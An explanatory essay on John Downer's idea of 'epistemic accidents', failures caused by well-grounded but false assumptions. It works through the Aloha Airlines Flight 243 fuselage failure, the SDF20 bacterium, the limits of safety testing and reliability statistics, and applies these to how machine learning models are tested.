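# Epistemic accidents: how wrong assumptions in AI systems cause failures that are hard to foresee

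## Background: accidents, tests and assumptions

An epistemic accident is a technological failure caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). The sociologist John Downer proposed the category in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) for man-made disasters in general, and illustrated it with an aviation accident. It could therefore apply to any technology, including AI, whose makers must vouch for it before they have seen every condition it will face. Whether a failure counts as an epistemic accident depends on what people could have known beforehand. Social scientists who study disasters had a fairly settled view on that question when Downer wrote, and he argued against it.

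### From broken parts to organisations

Until the late 1970s, the causes of technological disasters were studied almost entirely by engineers, who looked for the part that broke. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner (1976) studied the people involved. He read the public inquiries into three major disasters and found similar conditions behind them: rigid beliefs inside the institutions, smaller problems that drew attention away from bigger ones, outsiders' complaints that nobody took up, and difficulty passing information along. He called such disasters failures of foresight.

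The retrospective article *Barry Turner* sets out Turner's model, in which disasters develop in stages. People start with accepted beliefs about a hazard and precautions that match them. An "incubation period" follows, which lasted for years in his three cases. During this period, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate, and people miss or misread them. Another event then triggers the disaster, and after the rescue work people revise their beliefs.

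Turner had studied failures, but a group of social scientists based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied successes on nuclear aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. In their high reliability theory, these organisations have a good record because they are constantly preoccupied with failure. Staff expect errors, rehearse them, and in an emergency hand control to the experts on the spot. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes the record as an almost complete absence of catastrophes over several years, but that is a short time for judging very rare events.

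Reason's work moved the blame away from the nurse or pilot who makes the last mistake. In his "Swiss cheese" model, every layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in several layers happen to line up. Some holes are slips by the people at the controls. Others are "latent conditions", such as an unreliable alarm or a weak design, which designers and managers may have left in the system years earlier.

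The field's best-known term, the normalisation of deviance, comes from *System Effects* by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan. It describes how experts come to accept a machine's departure from its expected behaviour when nothing terrible follows. Vaughan studied NASA before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had expected to find managers who broke the rules, but found in the archives that the agency had consistently followed its own decision procedure.

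According to Downer, all this work assumes that signs come before an accident and that somebody could, at least in principle, have read them in time. He makes an exception for Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" traces some disasters to chance combinations of trivial faults. None of these writers thought that reading the signs was easy, but Reason says explicitly that people can find latent conditions and fix them before anything goes wrong. Vaughan thinks that NASA might have prevented both shuttle accidents, though she also explains why the danger signals did not look like danger signals to the engineers at the time. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, an odd result seemed too unusual to happen again, or the same anomaly turned up so often that engineers took it as a sign of normal operation. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly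 in hindsight and accepted that anyone's ability to prevent disaster is limited.

The premise still appears in current writing about AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call it a misconception that catastrophes such as Chernobyl and Bhopal were freak accidents. They argue that people knew the risks well beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Individual cases provide plenty of evidence for this, but as Perrow noticed, investigators examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. If the same odd readings turn up in a hundred plants that run safely for decades, they are poor evidence that anyone at the plant that exploded should have been alarmed.

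### How a dangerous machine gets its approval

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to persuade a regulator that it is safe. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The case for its safety rests on design theory, tests, a calculated failure rate and, in the end, the regulator's judgement.

Design theory is the body of formulas and rules engineers use to work out how strong a panel must be, how fast a crack will grow, and what should happen when something breaks. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guidance document for aircraft makers, describes the "fail-safe" concept, in which designers should assume that a single failure will happen and the aircraft must still be able to keep flying and land. They should also assume further failures on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is "extremely improbable".

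Tests then check the theory against real hardware. Kroll and colleagues repeat the engineers' distinction between verification, which checks whether the makers built the system right, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system. They point out that in both cases a specification is only as good as somebody's list of the conditions the machine will encounter.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the usual target failure rate comes from the objective that all of an aircraft's systems together cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the total equally among them allows each one a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in a billion hours.

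A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can observe such a rate before the aircraft enters service. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, multiplying the two rates gives a one in 10 billion chance that both fail in the same hour, which is well within the allowance. But if one cause can disable both pumps, that figure is too low, possibly by a factor of thousands. The allowance also assumes that the aircraft has 100 such failure conditions. An aircraft with 1,000, each exactly at its limit, would have ten times the accident rate that the objective permits. Kroll and colleagues add that the rate for a part often comes from its manufacturer and holds only if somebody maintains the part properly.

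Regulators know that these calculations rest on assumptions. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a later version of the guidance, has a section on justifying the assumptions and data sources behind an analysis. Someone still has to judge whether a justification is good enough, and Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, found that the FAA delegates much of the assessment to the manufacturers themselves. He argues that outside regulators inevitably face a knowledge barrier when they assess advanced technology, and his subtitle describes the result as "regulating the social in lieu of the technical".

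An imaginary stepladder shows how an assumption gets into each of these steps. The designer calculates the thickness of the rails from the weight of a heavy user and assumes the ladder stands level. The laboratory loads a new ladder on a dry concrete floor and assumes an old one will behave the same way. An analyst multiplies the failure rates of the rivets, which assumes they fail independently. The inspector who signs the certificate assumes the ladders in the shop match the one in the laboratory. These assumptions are sensible, but the first three can all be wrong if someone keeps the ladder in a damp shed for fifteen years, where the rivets corrode at the same time, and then sets it up on a lawn.

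### Rules that people write and rules that a model learns

In an ordinary computer program, people write the rules. A programmer might write a rule that moves any email to the junk folder if it comes from an unknown sender and contains the word "lottery". Anyone who reads code can find that rule, ask who chose it and think of legitimate emails it would misplace.

A developer who uses machine learning trains a model to sort messages instead of writing the rule herself. She first collects training data, say 100,000 old messages that people have already marked as junk or not junk. The model is a large mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out more or less random, so the model's first outputs are useless. A training program feeds in the messages, measures how far the outputs are from people's labels, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction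 that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling by much. The learned model is the formula with the final parameter values.

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in broadly the same way but on a far larger scale. The models have billions of parameters and are first trained to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train them further, with people or automatic checks scoring their answers.

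A model can do well on its training data by memorising it. Developers therefore keep back some of the marked messages as a test set and measure the finished model on those. If it sorts 990 out of 1,000 correctly, its accuracy is 99 per cent. Another common score, the "area under the curve" or AUC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen junk message as more junk-like than a randomly chosen honest one. This is the AUC in the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper. After testing, developers deploy the model on real inboxes, where it sorts messages that nobody has marked. They usually log what it does and use some of those logs to train the next version.

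AI models lack the kind of design theory that exists for airliners. Aircraft engineers have formulas that predict, before any test, roughly when a panel of a given thickness will fail. Researchers can inspect a model's parameters, but they generally cannot use them to predict how the model will handle a new kind of message. Evidence that the model works therefore depends much more on the test set, which usually comes from the same collection of old messages as the training data. Kroll and colleagues add that a benchmark score measures one component and does not establish that the whole system, including its users and surroundings, is safe.

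People also still make choices that work like written rules, even though no line of code expresses them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that helped to allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. The developers used the cost of each patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly worried about bias, but they did not see that the cost figures concealed it.

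### Chance and ignorance

Engineers separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is chance variation, such as which face a fair die will show next. Watching another thousand throws would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether a die is loaded, which a thousand throws would do a great deal to settle. The border between the two can depend on the observer. A coin toss is pure chance to the people betting on it, but much less so to somebody with a fast camera and a good model of how coins spin.

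The stepladder involves both kinds. Rivets from a single batch differ a little in strength, and a maker who pulls enough of them apart can measure the spread precisely without knowing which rivet will fail first. Fifteen damp winters have a definite effect on the rivets, but the maker may not know what it is. A calculated failure rate can account well for the spread in strength, but it can include the effect of damp only if somebody thought to add it.

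Downer also distinguishes gaps in knowledge that people know about from gaps that nobody has noticed. Engineers know, for instance, that they do not fully understand some of the chemical and nuclear reactions inside rockets and power plants. Perrow had identified these reactions as a source of failures, and Downer classes them as "known unknowns". Downer is interested in the unnoticed gaps, which he believes exist in every technical system, including the ones that engineers think they understand.

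The difference matters because people can act on a gap they know about. A ladder maker who knows that nobody has tested the rivets in damp conditions can run the test, fit thicker rivets or print a warning on the ladder. A maker who never thought about damp will do none of this, and the calculated failure rate will look normal.

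## What an epistemic accident is

Downer built the category from a single accident. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737-200 flying from Hilo to Honolulu, lost an 18-foot length of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. The wind swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft, and eight of the other 94 people on board suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui with rows of passengers sitting in the open air. Engineers had believed that a 737 could not fail this way, and Downer argues that they had good reason to.

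### Why Boeing expected a small hole

The air in an airliner's cabin is at a higher pressure than the air outside, so the fuselage stretches slightly on every flight and relaxes afterwards. Engineers call this a pressure cycle. Tens of thousands of cycles cause metal fatigue, in which cracks start at weak spots such as the edges of rivet holes and slowly grow.

The skin of the early 737s was 0.036 inch thick, just under a millimetre, according to the corrosion engineer Hashmi in *Revisiting Aloha Airline Flight 243*. Where two sheets of skin met, they overlapped by about three inches, and Boeing joined them with glue and three rows of rivets. According to *Boeing 737-200*, the FAA's review of the accident, Boeing intended the glue to carry the pressure load rather than the rivets.

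Boeing expected some cracks anyway and tried to limit the damage they could do. It put tear straps, bands of extra metal about 10 inches apart, behind the skin. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn aside, so that the skin opened like a flap over one small panel. Air would escape through the hole, the crew would notice and land, and the rest of the fuselage would hold. The design allowed for a rupture of up to 40 inches. Downer traces that figure to an estimate of the worst damage anyone expected, from a broken engine blade cutting through the cabin wall.

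Boeing tested both parts of this belief. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a fully pressurised section of fuselage to check that the straps would confine a rupture. The cuts crossed one strap, the holes stayed under 40 inches and the skin flapped open safely. To check that fatigue would not weaken the structure too soon, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design goal of 75,000 flights, and found no major cracks. The aircraft that flew as Flight 243 had made 89,680 flights, which was more than the design goal but about 60,000 short of the 150,000 cycles in the test.

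The fatigue test counted pressure cycles because engineers had long regarded them as the main cause of fatigue in a fuselage. Downer lists three other factors that mattered for this aircraft but that the test left out. The aircraft was 19 years old, and no laboratory could run a test for that long. It flew in warm, salty air, while the test section stood in a dry building. The glue in its joints was poor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, also suspected the glue. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the head of the FAA, says the test section probably stayed free of cracks because its joints were well bonded at the start.

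The glue was difficult to apply. It came on a cloth that workers had to keep on dry ice until just before they used it. If the cloth was too cold, water condensed on it, and if it warmed too early, the glue set before the sheets were in place. In a badly glued joint, salt water seeped between the sheets and corroded them, and the corrosion forced them further apart. The rivets then had to carry the load that Boeing had meant for the glue. Boeing had also cut the recesses for the rivet heads through the full thickness of the outer sheet, leaving a knife edge where stress built up. Cracks started at many neighbouring rivets at once, a pattern that engineers call multiple site damage.

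Engineers knew about multiple site damage before 1988 but did not think it especially dangerous, because they believed that no crack could grow from invisible to 40 inches long between two inspections. That may well be true of a single crack, but a row of short cracks can join up, like the perforations between two postage stamps, and form a long one almost immediately. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* confirms that designers had not originally accounted for this kind of damage.

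Loose tear straps may have contributed too. The abstract of *Boeing 737 Fuselage Structural Integrity Program* (1989) explains that Boeing had glued these reinforcing strips to the skin by the same cold process, that some had come loose, and that they were partly meant to stop tears. The same defect could therefore start cracks and disable the straps meant to stop them. In its letter, the NTSB leaves open whether cracks, loose straps or both defeated the design. Downer quotes a nearly identical passage from the board's full report, but with an ellipsis where the letter mentions the loose straps. The omission matters because airlines had been reporting loose straps since 1974.

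### The definition and its four conditions

Downer calls the false belief "a technological assumption" that people had "reasonable and logical reasons" to hold before the event. An assumption can be anything that a design, test or safety argument depends on being true, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

An epistemic accident must meet four conditions: an assumption was false, its falsity caused the accident, people had good grounds for it beforehand, and the available tests did not expose it. Without any one of these, the term would also cover other kinds of accident. The fourth condition is not in the wording of the definition, but the argument depends on it because a belief that has plainly failed a test is no longer well grounded.

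An epistemic accident must involve a false assumption, because otherwise the category would include ordinary bad luck. Suppose an airline knows that a certain pump fails about once in 100,000 hours, and one fails on a night when the crew cannot cope without it. The airline was right about the pump, so an engineer who reads the accident report will learn nothing new about pumps.

An accident is epistemic only if the false assumption caused it. Otherwise almost every accident would qualify, because most machines are designed using some theory that is not quite true. Downer mentions Newton's mechanics, which served engineers as well as Einstein's did until at least the middle of the twentieth century. If an airliner designed with Newton's equations flies into a mountain in fog, the crash is not an epistemic accident, because the inaccuracy of those equations did not cause it.

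The cause of the Flight 243 accident is not entirely certain. The missing roof fell into the sea and searchers never found it, so the NTSB had to work out where the failure began from the rest of the aircraft and its maintenance history. An engineer named Matt Austin has proposed a rival explanation, a "fluid hammer", which is a surge of pressure that occurs when something suddenly blocks a moving fluid. In Hashmi's illustrations of this theory, the hole trapped the flight attendant as the skin began to separate, and the upper fuselage then ruptured. If Austin is right, the straps may have worked at first, and the false assumption was that nothing would block the hole. Downer says that this would complicate his account without undermining it. But it would change which belief needed good grounds, and we would learn little about that belief from the tests with the blades and the pressure cycles.

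The requirement of good grounds excludes accidents caused by carelessness, wishful thinking or repeated mistakes. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, illustrates this with a bacterium called SDF20. In the late 1990s, a German company altered a common microbe so that it would turn crop waste into alcohol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then put the bacterium into living soil with wheat growing in it, and the wheat died within two weeks. If the microbe had escaped and killed crops, Downer would have called the disaster an epistemic accident. But if regulators went on testing in sterile soil and a later bacterium ruined the world's farmland, he would not, because they would be repeating a known mistake.

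SDF20 is a weak example in other respects. The disaster never happened, and a group of scientists disputed how close it had come. The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, withdrew her claim that the agency had formally approved field trials and accepted that her wider fears went beyond what she had observed.

The example is more useful for the condition about tests. If a test exposed the false belief and people ignored or misread the result, the accident is what Turner called a failure of foresight. But it is not obvious which tests count as available. A university group ran the revealing experiment on SDF20 with pots of soil and wheat, so it needed few resources. However, no rule required it, and the agency's methods suited chemicals better than living things. If "available" means any test that anyone could have run, almost no accident qualifies, because people can nearly always describe afterward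 a test that would have caught the problem. If it means only the tests that the rules required, a regulator with lax rules can excuse anything. A sensible standard between these two would count tests that a competent engineer had some reason to think of at the time and the resources to run.

Whether an accident counts as epistemic also depends on when people needed good grounds for the mistaken belief. Downer argues that the nuclear disaster at Fukushima in 2011 was at least partly an epistemic accident. The plant's flood defences worked as designed, but the designers had relied on a mistaken belief, which seismologists shared when the plant was built, about the largest earthquake that could happen offshore. In a footnote he admits that the science may have moved on by the time of the accident, and that his claim is weaker if operators have a duty to keep up with it. They surely have some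 such duty, because someone who runs a dangerous plant for decades has time to re-examine the original assumptions. Boeing, the FAA and Aloha Airlines also had time to re-examine theirs, over nearly twenty years.

### The term since 2010

Downer published the Aloha argument in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2011, in an article whose title begins "737-Cabriolet". He later cited this article, rather than the 2010 paper, as the source of the term "epistemic accident".

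Downer's 2019 chapter rewords the definition. The false belief is now an assumption "implicit in" the technology's design, and experts must have had "logically consistent grounds" for it. The first change helps, because people rarely state the beliefs they take most for granted. The second seems to lower the standard. Someone who trusts one favorable test and refuses to run another may be consistent but is not being reasonable. The 2010 wording is better on this point, because it asked for reasons that were reasonable as well as logical.

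The chapter also relies less on Aloha. It begins with SDF20 and presents the accident as a consequence of a general problem, that nobody can be sure a test has included everything that matters. The title of Downer's 2024 book, *Rational Accidents*, emphasizes how well people reasoned before the event, while "epistemic" emphasizes what they did not know. Neither term is ideal on its own, since an accident of this kind requires both sound reasoning and a false belief.

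### What people knew about the joint before April 1988

Flight 243's aircraft was the 152nd 737 that Boeing built. The glued joint had a long record of trouble by the time it failed, and the accounts by the FAA and the NTSB give the following sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Reports of corrosion in the joints begin. Boeing tells airlines how to seal them, which helps only partly. |
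| 1972 | Boeing gives up the glue and redesigns the joint, starting with the 292nd aircraft. It tells airlines to inspect the older joints for corrosion. |
| 1974 | Reports of loose tear straps begin. Boeing adds fatigue cracks to the inspection and warns that long use of a joint with failed glue will produce them. |
| 1984 | Aloha Airlines is the first to report such a crack on an aircraft in service. |
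| April 1987 | A foreign airline reports several more. |
| August 1987 | Boeing upgrades its advice to an alert and asks airlines to inspect all the joints. |
| October 1987 | Boeing finds multiple site cracking while testing a rear section of fuselage. At about the same time, the FAA makes inspection compulsory, but for only one joint on each side of the aircraft. |
| November 1987 | Boeing examines Aloha's fleet at the airline's request and finds the most heavily used aircraft in poor structural condition. |
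| April 1988 | The roof of Flight 243 comes off, probably starting at a joint that the FAA had not made it compulsory to inspect. |

A 1981 accident had also given a more general warning. A Far Eastern Air Transport 737-200 broke up over Taiwan, probably because of extensive corrosion in the lower fuselage. The FAA lists this as a related accident. The damage was in a different part of the aircraft, but it showed that corrosion could destroy a 737 in flight.

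This record undermines part of Downer's account. He counts the belief that the skin panels would be properly bonded among the assumptions that rested on the best information available. Boeing's engineers could reasonably have believed this when they ran the original tests, but by 1972 they knew that the bonding was unreliable in the first 291 aircraft. Downer also writes that when Boeing retested an old airframe, it performed just as the calculations predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the multiple site cracking that Boeing found in October 1987, six months before the accident.

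The belief about the tear straps lasted longer. The FAA concludes that people in the industry widely knew about the corrosion and the cracks but did not fully understand what they implied. Engineers expected a small flap to open before anything worse happened. The FAA lists the belief that straps would stop a running crack among the flawed assumptions behind the accident, and adds that several tests and the fleet's history had seemed to confirm it. These findings are the best support for Downer's reading.

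Boeing's belief also led it to omit inspections that might have shown the belief to be wrong. After the FAA tightened its rules in 1978 on how well an aircraft must tolerate damage, manufacturers drew up extra inspections for older models. Boeing left the thin fuselage skin off its list because it assumed that a crack would open a flap and everyone would notice. According to the NTSB, other manufacturers included the skin of their aircraft. This weakens the case that Boeing still had good grounds for its assumption in the 1980s, since competent engineers facing a similar choice had decided to inspect the skin.

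### Whether Aloha fits its own category

The strongest evidence against Downer is that the NTSB believed Aloha had enough information to find and repair the damage. The airline had already discovered a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s, along the same joint that failed on Flight 243. It also knew that its aircraft were exposed to corrosive conditions and flew more often than any other operator's.

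Aloha's maintenance schedule made matters worse. The airline did a major inspection every 15,000 flying hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but its flights were so short that its aircraft went through pressure cycles at about twice the rate Boeing had planned for. They therefore went through one and a half times as many cycles between inspections as Boeing had intended. The airline also divided each major inspection into 52 separate jobs spread over eight years, so nobody ever examined a whole aircraft at once.

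The inspectors had little training. Records showed that the man who trained one new inspector on the job had received two hours of formal instruction in the relevant techniques. Another inspector could not tell investigators what signs of corrosion to look for. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, popped rivets and flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 in the fleet. The board concluded that staff had come to accept the classic signs of corrosion as normal, which is very close to what Vaughan described at NASA.

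The FAA adds that the compulsory inspection would have found cracks on Flight 243's aircraft if inspectors had done it properly. These cracks were in a different joint from the one that probably failed first, but were the same kind of damage. The NTSB's final report named the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage as the probable cause.

Downer responds to this verdict in a footnote. He says that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that any airline's maintenance looks messier under close examination than on paper. He also thinks it telling that Aloha faced few sanctions, if any. The Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* reports that one board member dissented because he thought responsibility should be spread across the airline system, which had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft. The airline insisted that it had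 complied fully with the FAA's requirements.

These are fair objections to putting all the blame on Aloha, but they barely support the claim that the accident was unforeseeable. The dissenting member thought that more people should have acted sooner. An airline can follow every rule and still have good reason to know that something is wrong. The messiness of all maintenance could explain a few missing signatures, but investigators found corrosion on almost every aircraft.

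So Aloha only partly meets the condition that the mistaken belief had good grounds. When Boeing designed the 737, its engineers had good reason to think that the straps would confine a rupture. By the end of 1987, that belief was much harder to defend, because Boeing knew that straps were coming loose and that cracks were forming at many rivets at once. The airline's belief that its aircraft were sound had little to support it. Poor maintenance explains why the joint had so many cracks, and Boeing's mistaken belief about the straps explains why the cracks opened an 18-foot hole instead of a flap.

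Downer accepts that readers may prefer a more conventional explanation of Aloha, and says he uses the case to illustrate his argument rather than to prove it. He thinks it follows from logic alone that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best-founded beliefs contain some uncertainty. This does not quite follow, since both premises could be true even if the false beliefs that cause accidents were all badly founded. That would be surprising, given how many well-founded beliefs have turned out to be false, but we need real cases to rule it out and to find out how common epistemic accidents are.

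### Whether it happened again

In March 2010, Downer wrote that there had never been another incident like Aloha, because engineers had changed their understanding of fatigue and of the straps. This is true only if a similar incident must involve losing a large part of the cabin. Fatigue cracks opened holes in the fuselages of two Southwest Airlines 737s, one in 2009 and the other, Flight 812, in 2011. Both aircraft landed without loss of life, and the holes were far smaller than the 18 feet of roof that Aloha lost. Hashmi's account of aviation after Aloha includes a photograph of Flight 812's torn skin.

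In its 1989 letter, the NTSB had warned of further trouble with the joints. It was satisfied with the repair to the top row of rivets, but expected cracks to develop eventually in the lower row because the repair would keep the early 737s flying longer. These cracks would be invisible from outside because the outer sheet covered them. Engineers learned from Aloha that small cracks can join up and make the straps ineffective, but inspectors still had to find the cracks in time.

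## Why tests cannot expose every wrong assumption

If Boeing had run its fatigue test on a badly glued fuselage in salty air, it might have found out that the roof of a 737 could come off. Downer argues that engineers can never be sure beforehand that a test includes everything that matters, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of relevance. He bases his claim that some accidents are unavoidable on this problem.

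### The argument

Written out as a list of premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every safety test leaves out part of the world in which people will use the machine.
2. Testers rely on theory to judge which parts they can leave out.
3. The evidence for that theory comes from other tests, which also left things out.
4. No test can therefore show that its own omissions are harmless.
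5. So a belief about a machine can be false even though engineers have good grounds for it and every test agrees with it.
6. Some false beliefs of this kind will cause accidents, and those accidents will be epistemic.

A test that left nothing out would be useless. Downer gives the example of a laboratory that measures a metal's strength and strictly controls moisture, temperature and impurities so that it can compare samples. A safety test, by contrast, should reproduce everything that might affect the result except the danger itself, which is why test pilots fly new airliners without passengers. In both cases, the testers must know which conditions make a difference, but the possible conditions are endless and testers can control only a few.

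To check that a jet engine can survive hitting a bird, for example, testers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, reports long-running disputes about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Each improvement to the test comes from a theory about what damages an engine. Testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but someone first had to suspect that moisture mattered.

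A test provides no evidence about a problem that nobody thought to test for. De Havilland tested the pressurised cabin of its Comet, the first jet airliner. According to Downer, the tests did not perfectly reproduce some important conditions, so they missed the stress that built up at the corners of the square windows. Two Comets broke up in the first four months of 1954.

### The philosophers and sociologists behind it

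In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a physicist never tests a hypothesis on its own. To predict what an instrument will show, she must also assume that the instrument works, that the sample is pure and that nothing is interfering. If the prediction fails, she knows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but she cannot deduce which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to knowledge as a whole in 1951, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Duhem was mostly concerned with failed predictions, but successful safety tests have a similar weakness, since a machine may pass only because some harmful condition was missing.

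The sociologist Harry Collins found this kind of circular problem among physicists who were arguing in the 1970s about whether an American physicist, Joseph Weber, had detected gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Rivals built detectors and saw nothing. To judge whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether waves strong enough for it to register were reaching the Earth, and to find that out they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Engineers are better off than Weber's rivals because they can eventually compare a test with what happens in service, although an airliner in service is carrying passengers.

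Trevor Pinch and Donald MacKenzie applied these ideas about science to engineering. Pinch, whom Downer quotes, wrote that tests bring engineers closer to the real world "but not all the way". MacKenzie studied tests of American nuclear missiles. The test missiles flew west from California to the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. He found that some of the engineers involved privately doubted how much the test flights proved about a real attack.

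David Bloor, another sociologist, argued for finitism, the view that no finite body of evidence fully determines which claims are true. He argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, because the people who hold them often cannot tell them apart. Downer applies this to machines. Before the accident, the engineers' mistaken belief looked just like their correct ones, and they had reached it by the same methods. Downer adds that a machine has a true state, which a crash can make obvious, and that some claims have much better support than others.

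The argument about tests depends on very little of Bloor's wider programme, which remains controversial among philosophers. Someone who thinks science steadily approaches the truth can still accept that a laboratory cannot reproduce every condition in which a machine will operate.

Although tests and theories depend on each other, engineers can often catch a mistake by checking a theory against evidence from several unrelated sources, because the mistake would have to survive all of them. But the sources may be less independent than they look. At Fukushima, according to Downer, the regulators assessed the flood defences with models that contained the same earthquake assumptions as the design, so the assessment was not an independent check on those assumptions.

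### The bacterium in sterile soil

A routine test can itself rest on an assumption. The US Environmental Protection Agency tested SDF20, an engineered bacterium, in sterile soil, but it later killed wheat in living soil. The bacterium was meant to turn crop waste into alcohol, and farmers were supposed to spread the leftover sludge on their fields as fertiliser. Researchers in Oregon noticed that the sludge still contained live bacteria, which harmed the wheat by interacting with micro-organisms that sterile soil lacks. Downer adds that the other tests required by the federal laws on toxic substances and pesticides would not have revealed the danger either.

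However, the missing condition was not obscure. Farmers were going to put the sludge on living soil with crops in it, and the Oregon researchers thought to test this without an accident to prompt them. The case is good evidence that official tests contain assumptions nobody has examined, but it does little to show that a careful person could not have found this one.

People still dispute how close the danger came. Elaine Ingham, who led the Oregon team, told a New Zealand royal commission in 2001 that only her team's study had stopped field trials, and that SDF20 might otherwise have spread around the world and devastated crops. Three scientists, Walter, Berridge and Tribe, wrote a rebuttal. Ingham withdrew her claim of formal approval, but Downer thinks the agency would eventually have approved trials. That is plausible, but nobody can check it now.

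The dispute over how far the bacterium would have spread also depends on whether test results apply outside the lab. The experiment that exposed the weakness of the sterile-soil test had omissions too. Ingham's team published its results in 1999 under a title that mentions wheat growing in sandy soil. Extending them to the world's farmland requires assuming that other soils and crops would react the same way and that SDF20 could outcompete its natural relative outdoors. Downer considers this reasonable because the natural bacterium is found everywhere, but Ingham's critics did not accept it.

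Downer assumed that the agency later changed its tests, but he admits in a footnote to the submitted draft of his chapter that he had not checked.

### How long a clean record has to be

Even a test that left out nothing important would have to run for a very long time to prove that a machine is extremely reliable. Suppose a machine fails by chance at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ is 3/n, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, and if λ is higher, the probability is lower. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of a machine that has run for n hours without failing.

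The usual standard for critical aircraft systems is less than one failure in a billion hours. To show through testing that a system meets this standard, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one unit would take about 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand units would take about 342 years.

Two papers from 1993 made the problem well known among software engineers. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running a single unit should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 units would cut the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate, and Butler and Finelli note that testers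 can rarely afford more than ten units.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has not yet failed will keep running. For an observer who begins with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of another billion requires a billion hours without failure first. An engineer who can test for only a thousand hours but wants an even chance of a million more must already more or less believe, before testing starts, that the system will run that long.

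Littlewood and Strigini show that the standard of one in a billion is not excessive. A system that only just meets it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. Requirements have also been getting stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, compare two British nuclear power stations. The protection system at Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the limit for a newer design about twenty years later was once in a billion.

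### Attempts to shorten the wait

Engineers can sometimes test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a laboratory can test each input in a tenth of a second, the first failure can be expected after 1.3 years of testing. This does not help with flight controls, because they already handle ten or more inputs every second. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more testing than in 1993. They say the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was correct.

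Testers also fix the faults they find, which should improve the program, but they find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones take increasingly long to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trends from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

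A company might point to its past successes instead. If its method has produced ten very reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not be as good. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones in every important respect, which is the problem of relevance again. Mathematical proof has the same problem, because it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings and cannot show that the description is accurate.

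Aviation engineers usually address this problem with redundancy. They add backup parts and multiply the parts' failure rates together. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that this multiplication can, without another test, make a pair of parts look ten thousand times more reliable than either one, as long as engineers assume that nothing will disable both at once.

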